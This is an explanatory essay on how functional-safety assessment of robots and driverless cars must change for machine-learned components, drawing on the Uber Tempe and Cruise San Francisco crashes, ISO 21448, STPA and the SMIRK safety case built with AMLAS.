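# Assuring machine learning in safety-critical robots, and what it should change in safety assessment

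## How safety assessment works, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical robot is a machine whose failure can injure or kill someone, such as a driverless car, a drone, a factory arm or, more recently, a humanoid. Before such a machine goes into use, its makers have to produce justified confidence that it is safe enough for that use, and engineers call this work assurance. They developed its methods for machines designed on paper and programs written line by line. Robots increasingly see and move using machine learning, in which a computer sets a component's behaviour by training it on data. No programmer wrote that behaviour and nobody can determine it by inspecting the finished component, so several steps of the established method no longer work.

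Four standards carry most of that method:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and the parent of many narrower ones.
- ISO 13849 covers the control systems of machinery, factory robots included.
- ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.
- DO-178C covers aircraft software.

They share the concept of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protective systems working correctly, including when parts fail. A sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats is part of functional safety, while heat-resistant insulation on the motor is not, although both protect against fire.

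### The conventional method

For example, a worker might enter a robot arm's factory cell every ten minutes to bring new parts, and the arm must stop each time. A laser scanner near the floor monitors the area around the arm.

Work on the cell begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers define the limits of the machine (its reach, its loads, who will use it and how) and list what could hurt someone in each phase of its life, from set-up to cleaning and repair. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) splits the central hazard of such a cell into two conditions, that the arm is heading for a shared area and that the operator is heading there too. Removing either condition prevents the collision. The list must also cover mistakes and misuse. In a similar cell modelled in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022), entering the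 scanner's field stops the robot, but a worker can also start the robot in an override mode in which the scanner does not stop it. Finding cases like that depends largely on experience, expert judgement and checklists, according to *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (2021).

Designers deal with the hazards they find in a fixed order. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide to ISO 13849 from the German accident insurers' research institute, puts inherently safe design first, then safeguards, then instructions and warnings. A lighter arm would be the best answer here. If the work requires a heavy one, the cell needs a safety function, which is a function that keeps risk acceptable, in this case by stopping the arm when a person comes near.

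A safety function needs one requirement for what it does and another for how dependably it does it. In a basic guide to IEC 61508, IEC (2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second, and the guide sets the required dependability at the second of four grades. For the arm, the requirement might be that it stands still within half a second of a person entering the scanner's field, and stays still until someone presses a reset button outside the cell. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so the edge of the field must lie at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's furthest reach. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains that, under the current edition of ISO 13849-1, the specification must also cover matters such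 as operating modes, loss of power, and which safety function takes priority when two conflict.

An integrity level is the grade of rigour or reliability required. Machinery engineers use performance levels (PL) from a to e, IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. The last grade is the strictest in all three scales, whereas aviation's design assurance levels (DAL) run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. ISO 13849 bases the choice of level on whether the injury would be serious (normally irreversible), whether a person is exposed often (as a rule of thumb, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether the person could still get out of the way. The arm could cause serious injury and people are often exposed to it,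 so the procedure leads to PL d if the arm moves slowly enough to dodge and PL e if it doesn't.

Each level corresponds to a range of PFHD, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour of the safety function. A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves the arm moving when it should stop, but not if it stops the arm unnecessarily.

| PL (ISO 13849) | SIL (IEC 61508) | PFHD | At the upper limit, one dangerous failure in |
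|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| none | 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 shortens the abbreviation to PFH and calls it an average frequency instead of a probability, but these changes have no technical consequences.

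Engineers can now design the stop function, which runs from the scanner through a safety controller to the drives and brakes. They add up the PFHD of each link in this chain. Suppose the scanner contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the controller 10⁻⁸ and the drives and brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the band for PL d. If the total were too high, the designers could use more reliable parts, duplicate the channels so that a single fault does not disable the stop, or add self-tests that detect a fault before the next person walks in. They also choose a safe state, the condition the machine enters when something fails. For an arm, this is traditionally standstill with the power off, so that a broken wire also stops it.

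These calculations concern random hardware failures. No one can predict when a particular relay contact will weld shut or a transistor will burn out, but across thousands of parts these failures occur at a rate that manufacturers can measure. Systematic faults have no such rate. If someone draws the scanner field 20 cm too small or swaps two signals in the program, every copy of the cell has the fault from its first day. The fault causes a failure whenever certain conditions arise, which can include "some particular combination of inputs", according to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety. Only a change to the design, the manufacture or the documents removes it. Software does not wear out, so conventional assessment treats all software faults as systematic and relies on rigorous processes to prevent them, with stricter measures at higher integrity levels. Good PFHD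 figures do not protect against systematic faults. Hauke and colleagues point out that a single overvoltage can disable two redundant controllers at once.

Verification means checking the result against the requirements. Software teams commonly follow a "V", working down one side from specification through design to code, then up the other side with a test for each stage. For the arm as a whole, engineers compare the PL achieved with the PL required. They then run the arm at full speed and full load, trip the scanner and measure how long the arm takes to stop.

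Aviation goes further. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code without a requirement counts as a certification finding even if it works. Developers must also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have exercised, because code that no requirement-based test reaches may hide a function that nobody intended.

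Finally, someone other than the author has to check the work. Hauke and colleagues recommend that someone outside the project inspect even the first specification, and in aviation the requirements for independence increase with the assurance level.

### How training produces a component

A robot can have learned components in perception and in control. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as "person, two metres to the left". *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) quotes a textbook definition of control as making some quantity in the system, such as the speed of a joint, conform to a desired value.

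The learned component is usually a neural network, a long calculation with adjustable numbers. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, write a small one as F(x) = Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where x is the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each unit i multiplies the input values by its weights wᵢ, adds the products and an offset bᵢ, and passes the sum through a fixed curve φ. The network then adds the units' results, weighted by vᵢ. Larger networks stack many layers of these units.

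In supervised learning, people collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether an image contains a person. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, the component acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called a reward rather than being shown the right answer. It might receive a point for each part it places and a large penalty for touching anything else. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers commonly freeze the weights after training and install the result as a fixed program, though some systems continue learning in service.

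### Where the assumptions fail

Suppose the factory wants to replace the laser scanner with a camera and a learned person detector. A scanner reacts to anything in its field, so a stray pallet halts production, and it covers only a thin slice of the room.

The scanner's requirement was precisely defined as detecting an object of at least a certain size inside a certain boundary. An engineer could not fully define "stop when the camera shows a person". People crouch, carry crates that hide half the body, or reach round a machine so that only a hand shows. The designers of a driverless car have the same problem with "pedestrian", which has to include wheelchair users, children on scooters and someone pushing a bicycle. No list of such cases is complete, and nobody knows how to translate one into conditions on pixels. In practice, engineers use labelled examples in place of a full specification,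 and these cover what somebody thought to photograph. A detector can therefore miss a person even though nothing has broken. Safety engineers call this a performance insufficiency and treat it in a separate automotive standard, ISO 21448.

Even where a requirement exists, nobody can trace it into the network. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that tracing in aviation lets the developer justify each line of code as the implementation of some requirement. A network's code is a few generic lines of multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on the weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map the weights to specific functions. An assessor cannot identify which weights detect crouching people, for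 example, or which weights serve no requirement. The assessor therefore also loses tracing as a check for unintended behaviour.

Code coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it no longer shows how much of the program's behaviour the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, branches determine behaviour. For example, a robot stops if the field is occupied and otherwise continues. Tests that take every branch have therefore exercised each of these behaviours at least once. A network performs the same multiplications whatever the image shows. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input was enough to reach 100 per cent code coverage, so a developer could meet the coverage objective with a single photograph, even one of an empty room.

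Testing a conventional machine also relies on continuity. If the arm stops in time with a load of 5 kg and with one of 10 kg, engineers will trust it with 7 kg, because the physics changes predictably between those loads. That inference is unsafe for neural networks. Since 2013 researchers have shown many times that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer. Braband and Schäbe add that one wrong answer near the boundary between two classes probably means a whole region of wrong answers around it, so a single error in testing could indicate many errors in use.

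Machine learning also makes it harder to reassess a system after maintenance. An engineer who alters the reset logic of the old cell can show that the scanner software is untouched and repeat only the affected tests. Retraining a network, however, changes most of its weights at once. If the developers add a thousand pictures of crouching workers to the training data, the new detector may find crouching workers but miss some standing ones that the old detector found, and only repeating the whole evaluation would reveal this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse version of the problem. If an outside supplier maintains the model, it can be updated without notice, so that the configuration in use is no longer the one the assessor approved.

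It is unclear whether failing to detect a person counts as a random or a systematic failure. Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned component as a statistical model with a failure probability, and counting that probability toward the same limit as random hardware failures. Under this proposal, the arm's detector could miss at most about one entry in six million, even if the hardware never failed, because the worker enters six times an hour and PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Operating experience is also a slow way to prove that a component meets its limit. Braband and Schäbe say SIL 4 would need 300 million failure-free hours, and they find even smaller totals hard to accumulate in practice.

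A more basic objection is that the proposal relies on a failure rate, which makes sense when failures occur independently, as when transistors burn out. A detector that cannot cope with orange overalls under sodium lamps will fail whenever they occur together, so its average failure rate is irrelevant in a factory that has both. That looks like a systematic fault that nobody can locate. Ladkin notes that experts still dispute whether statistical methods should be used to evaluate safety-related software at all. The proposal does at least make developers quantify misses, but the figure is reliable only to the extent that the test conditions match those in the factory.

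### AI in existing standards

IEC 61508 does not ban AI, although people often cite it as doing so. In the 2010 edition, a table of software techniques in Part 3 lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. The entry is neutral at SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) reports. Developers may use a technique that is "not recommended" if they can justify the choice to the assessor. The entry is also specifically about AI for fault correction, meaning software that reacts to a fault in the control system. Braband and Schäbe read the objection as one of predictability, because a control system that reconfigures itself after a fault could do anything. The table has no entry for a learned detector that does its ordinary job.

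The larger obstacle is that the techniques the standard does recommend assume that engineers can analyse the software's internal workings. Ladkin makes this point about "black box" software in general. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, but its guidance is not binding. Machinery standards mostly do not settle how to assess AI. ISO (2021), a report on machine learning in machinery, excludes AI in safety-related sensors, a category that would include the arm's new detector, and the software chapter of ISO 13849-1:2023 has no specific requirements for AI.

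Aviation was more open about the matter. On 30 April 2021 the standards body SAE International published AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*, written by a joint committee with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. In this gap analysis, the committee compared the software, hardware and system standards for aircraft and ground equipment with the way developers build learned systems, and set out what a new standard would need. SAE International says the purpose was to understand how and why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for this technology. According to Zietsman, the successor, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, was still in development in June 2026, with a target of December.

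Dmitriev and colleagues found that the AIR6988 analysis lacked detail on individual objectives, so they checked each DO-178C objective against a network that stops learning before it enters service. They concluded that a developer can satisfy every objective at Level D, one step above no safety effect. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so the tracing problem doesn't arise. This result depends more on the short list of objectives at Level D than on any progress with tracing, and it doesn't help at the levels where a failure could kill people.

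### Safety cases

If a fixed list of techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) no longer fits, the developer has to argue that the particular system is safe. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, reaches this conclusion about SIL-based rules for machinery. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, also expects "alternative safety arguments" to fill the gap between AI and conventional good practice.

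The usual vehicle is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Rail, aerospace and nuclear engineers used safety cases long before machine learning. Lee and colleagues describe their common anatomy as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false. Evidence is a test result, a calculation, a review record or the like. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. For the original arm with its laser scanner, a fragment with three levels could look like this:

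- Claim: in automatic operation, the arm is acceptably safe for people who walk into its cell.
  - Sub-claim: the scanner detects everyone who crosses the edge of its field.
    - Evidence: the scanner's certificate, and tests with a leg-sized rod all along the edge.
  - Sub-claim: the arm stands still before a person can reach it.
    - Evidence: stopping times measured at full speed and load, and the distance calculation.
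  - Sub-claim: the stop function meets PL d.
    - Evidence: the PFHD total of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the records of software reviews and tests.

The top-level argument is that a walking person gets hurt only if the scanner misses them, the arm stops too late, or the stop function fails. A critic can challenge this by asking about someone who was already inside the cell when the arm restarted. The hazard analysis should cover that situation, and if it doesn't, the safety case needs another sub-claim.

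Most of this structure still applies when the camera replaces the scanner. The stopping distance has to be recalculated, because the detector takes time to process each image. The PFHD total still covers a failed camera or processor. But the rod tests can no longer support the first sub-claim, so a success rate on test images replaces them. That rate supports the sub-claim only to the extent that the images resemble the people, clothes and lighting in this factory, and someone has to argue that they do. AMLAS, a published method for building safety cases for learned components, divides that argument into smaller claims about requirements, data, training and testing.

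## Two driverless-car crashes without a hardware failure

Performance insufficiencies have already contributed to serious crashes on public roads. Investigators found no failed hardware after a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 or a severe injury in San Francisco in 2023. PFHD figures would not have shown the risk of either crash, because they cover only hardware failures.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

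On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system was travelling through Tempe at 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died. The timeline below comes from the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

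| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | outside the car's path | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between standing still and along the next lane | none |
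| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | emergency detected, braking held back |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | audible alert, plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator turns the wheel |

The sensors first detected her about 107 metres away, early enough for the car to stop. With full braking, it could have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The failure was in predicting where she was going.

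The software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracked movements. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, though it could extrapolate the movement of someone it had tracked continuously as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian, and each time her class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed her walking steadily toward the car's lane. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either stationary or moving along the next lane.

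Engineers have to expect any perception system to misclassify sometimes. But discarding the track was a design rule, and a reviewer could have questioned it without looking inside a neural network.

The braking rules used up most of the remaining time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

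The NTSB accepted that a short delay can be technically reasonable in a system prone to false alarms, but found that not braking hard to lessen an unavoidable impact increased the risk. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only modestly. Uber later removed the delay, allowed hard braking in unavoidable collisions and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³.

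The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake controller had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but they make it plausible that the original car was safer in this situation than the modified one. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, and left the factory system on.

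The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for relying on her as the last safeguard. People monitor automation poorly, and they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Yet Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely checked video from the driver-facing cameras.

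In effect, the operator was the car's safety function, and nobody had established how dependable a person is in that role. Uber's driverless-car division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of road testing. The division removed protections to avoid false alarms, prevent radar interference and simplify the operator's task, but no one was responsible for assessing the combined effect of removing them.

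### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis without drivers. Wessling (2022) reported in *How safe are Cruise robotaxis?* that they had covered 500,000 driverless miles without a major incident. On 2 October 2023, one of the taxis was crossing an intersection beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian walking against the signal passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

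Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted review of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the first impact only by starting to brake 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the woman landed in its lane, but it sent the braking command about half a second later. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the danger began earlier and that a more cautious approach would have left more time. The taxi had accelerated while she was in the crosswalk ahead, and its own data showed that she and the Nissan were on a collision course.

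There is much less disagreement about the second movement. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The taxi continued because of a chain of errors:

1. The software detected a collision and looked up the object's last tracked position to work out which side of the car it had hit.
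2. The woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could see only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The track therefore put her at the side of the car when she was in front of it.
3. The software classed the event as a side impact. The rules for a side impact called for a pull-over to the edge of the road, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop.
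4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over rules allowed it to stay. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled in the stored map, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the car's response. The collision rules treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, the category that includes pedestrians, so the response depended on where she was. The map error is arguably an ordinary systematic fault that conventional data checks are meant to catch. The wrong impact location is a performance insufficiency, since the lidar worked but had no clear view of her.

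Cruise intended the pull-over to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the driverless-car counterpart of a safe state. Standstill is normally safe for a factory arm, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so designers may prefer that it stop at the kerb. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stopped condition and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. In this crash, the pull-over itself was dangerous. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles. In the recall notice quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company described the defect as an attempt to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions.

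### Performance insufficiency and ISO 21448

ISO 21448, which supplements ISO 26262, covers hazards like these under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO (2022) published the first full edition four years after the Tempe crash and a year before the San Francisco crash.

The standard distinguishes performance insufficiencies, such as an unstable classification, from insufficiencies of specification, where the designers asked for the wrong behaviour or left something out. Each crash involved both kinds. Uber's software classified the woman inconsistently, and its designers had not provided for people who cross between crosswalks. Cruise's software located the pedestrian incorrectly, and its designers had allowed the car to move after hitting someone without confirming that the person was clear.

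An insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, sets off unsafe behaviour. In Tempe this condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. In San Francisco it was a person on the ground, close to the front bumper and mostly hidden from the lidar. Harm follows if the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone and nobody intervenes in time. Engineers can therefore reduce the risk by correcting the insufficiency, keeping the car away from the triggering condition, or making intervention more likely.

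ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian uses a marked crosswalk, and the car tracks and yields to them. | A pedestrian crosses between crosswalks, and the developers know that the software does not expect it. |
| **Unknown** | A street parade that nobody has tested, but which the car would handle correctly. | A collision leaves a person under the car, and nobody has realised that the car may then pull over. |

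Developers start with the known hazardous scenarios, which they can address by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to operate. Uber did both after the crash and at first restricted its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Developers then test whether the remaining risk in the known scenarios is acceptable.

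Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder, because no one can write a test for a situation they have not thought of. Developers search for them with long test drives, randomised simulations and systematic analysis. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known group, where engineers can deal with it. Developers can never prove that they have found every scenario, so they have to argue that the remaining unknown risk is small enough, and keep watching for new scenarios once the cars are in service.

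Some people in a company can also know about a scenario that the design leaves out. Uber's software made no provision for jaywalkers, although the company trained its operators to watch for them and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's test cars had driven the route of the crash about 50,000 times.

### STPA and the Cruise pull-over

In a conventional failure analysis, engineers ask what happens if each part of a system breaks. This method would have missed the pull-over, because the sensors, computer and motor all worked. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts instead from the commands that control the system. Analysts look for situations in which a command would be unsafe, whether or not anything has failed. This suits learned components, because analysts can define an unsafe command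 without knowing how a network's weights produced it.

An STPA of the pull-over would begin with the losses to prevent, here death or injury. The hazards that could lead to them include the car moving while a person is under it and the car being stopped in a lane where other traffic could hit it. The analysis needs to include both because a measure against one can make the other more likely.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The driving software commands the motor, brakes and steering, and receives data from the cameras, lidar, collision detector and wheel sensors. Above it are remote assistants, who at Cruise worked in Arizona and could advise the car when it requested help. Above them are the managers and engineers who decide when the car has to wait for that advice.

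The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For "pull over after a collision", the results might be:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays in a fast lane and another vehicle hits it. |
| Given when unsafe | The car pulls over with a person underneath. |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car pulls over before a remote assistant has checked for people. |
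| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car keeps pulling over after its wheels start to slip against an obstruction. |

All but the first happened in San Francisco. The software had requested remote help, but the car was already moving when the assistants connected. A wheel began to spin 3.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest five seconds later.

In the last step, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. For a pull-over with a person under the car, they would examine what information the software needs to rule that out, and how that information could be wrong. The lidar has blind areas near the bumper. The track may be out of date. The side camera may show legs that the software fails to recognise, as happened in this crash. Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the training data contained no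 pictures of legs sticking out from under a car.

The analysts derive requirements from these scenarios. An obvious one is that after any collision that might involve a person, the car must stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The taxi could have applied this rule without better perception, because it had already detected a collision and was treating the object as a vulnerable road user.

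### Would analysts have found these hazards beforehand?

After suspending Cruise's permits, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to demonstrate changes to its analysis of hazards to vulnerable road users before it would consider reinstatement. The department evidently thought hazard analysis was part of the remedy, but it is harder to establish whether a better analysis would have prevented the crash.

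The evidence is strong in the Tempe case. Jaywalking was in the training course, and the braking delay and the disabled Volvo system were deliberate decisions. An analyst who considered "brake" as a command would have identified "given too late" as a danger almost at once, and would have seen that the operator received no alert during the delay. But Uber hardly needed STPA for this, because a competent conventional hazard analysis, repeated whenever someone removed a protection, could have raised the same objections. Someone would still have needed the authority to act on them.

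The San Francisco crash is a harder case. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", but he considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into another lane. The company had prescribed an emergency stop for frontal impacts, which suggests its engineers had considered the danger of driving on after hitting someone. They seem not to have allowed for the software getting the location of the impact wrong, and the last step of STPA is designed to find that sort of gap.

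But hindsight makes the method look more effective than it is. The analysis above focuses on the pull-over because it is known to have hurt someone. A team working before the crash would have had to examine every command the car could give. University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, a guide for developers of autonomous systems, mentions an STPA of a single driving function that produced more than 1,000 causal factors. A blind spot near the bumper could easily have been on such a list without anyone giving it priority. The opposite hazard was also much more visible in 2023, when San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes.

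The simulations after the Tempe crash have a similar weakness. Uber reported that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, but by then its engineers knew which situation the software had to handle. Neither crash provides evidence from a fairer test of STPA, which would give the original design documents to analysts who had never heard of the crash and count both the real hazards they ranked highly and the false leads they pursued.

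The best reply to the hindsight objection is that the hazard could have been identified without foreseeing the whole chain of events. The combination of the raised leg, the lost track and the wrong map label was improbable, but a car moving with a person underneath is a fairly obvious hazard. A rule to stay still would have prevented it in many different circumstances. The rule would also have left more taxis stopped in traffic lanes, when the city was already complaining about them.

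## A safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

Hazard analysis can establish which errors of a pedestrian detector are dangerous, but developers must still argue that their own detector makes few enough of them. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system, along with the software, images and test results.

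SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for country roads. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. It works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If less than four seconds remain, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few fixed rules check that the detection is plausible (pedestrians do not fly, for example).
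4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The developers kept the operational design domain (ODD) very small so they could complete the argument. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane road through green fields, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The ODD excludes people sitting or lying on the road, so a case like the woman in front of the Cruise taxi would be outside SMIRK's scope.

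### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, by the method's developers (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), describes six stages that run alongside development. A problem in one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

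| Stage | What the team produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the learned component, and the safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in the stated surroundings. |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a review of them | The measurable requirements capture the intent of the original ones. |
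| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets, and checks on them | The data are good enough to develop and test the model. |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and the developers' own test results | The team developed the model in a suitable way. |
| 5. Verification | Test results on data that played no part in development | The model meets its requirements on new inputs. |
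| 6. Deployment | Tests of the complete system, and arrangements for monitoring it | The requirements still hold once the model is in the machine. |

AMLAS supplies a template argument for each stage, with blanks for the details of the system. The team fills in the blanks, attaches the evidence and states its assumptions. For SMIRK, this came to 34 documents, data sets and other items. The scoping template includes the assumption that the vehicle's hazard analysis has found the right requirements. If that analysis missed a hazard, the team could complete every later stage successfully without discovering it.

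SMIRK's hazard workshop identified two hazards. The detector could miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal but leaves the driver a chance to brake. It could also cause "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. The team rated ghost braking slightly less severe but much harder for the driver to counteract.

### From a vehicle requirement to numbers

At vehicle level, SMIRK has a single safety requirement: to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In the second stage, the team split it in two. The "if" became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever less than four seconds remain. The "only if" became a requirement to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. The team then set numerical limits:

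- **Detection rate:** at least 93 per cent within 80 metres.
- **Misses:** no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres.
- **False alarms:** no more than one per thousand images within 80 metres.
- **Consecutive images:** no more than one miss in five, for 99 per cent of all runs of five images.
- **Position error:** no more than 50 cm.
- **Speed:** at least ten images a second.

Further requirements cover robustness. The detector must find upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance.

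The limit on consecutive misses matters because a single missed image delays detection by only a tenth of a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels about 2 metres, but a long run of misses could use up all four seconds. It is also stricter than the 7 per cent limit. If a detector missed 7 per cent of images at random, the share of five-image runs with two or more misses would be 1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or about 4 per cent. Real misses also tend to cluster, because whatever makes a person hard to see in one image is usually still there in the next.

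The team adapted most of these limits from an earlier study of crossings, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), and took the 93 per cent figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. It then checked that figure in a feasibility study and in tests of the complete system. Nobody derived the limits from a tolerable number of accidents.

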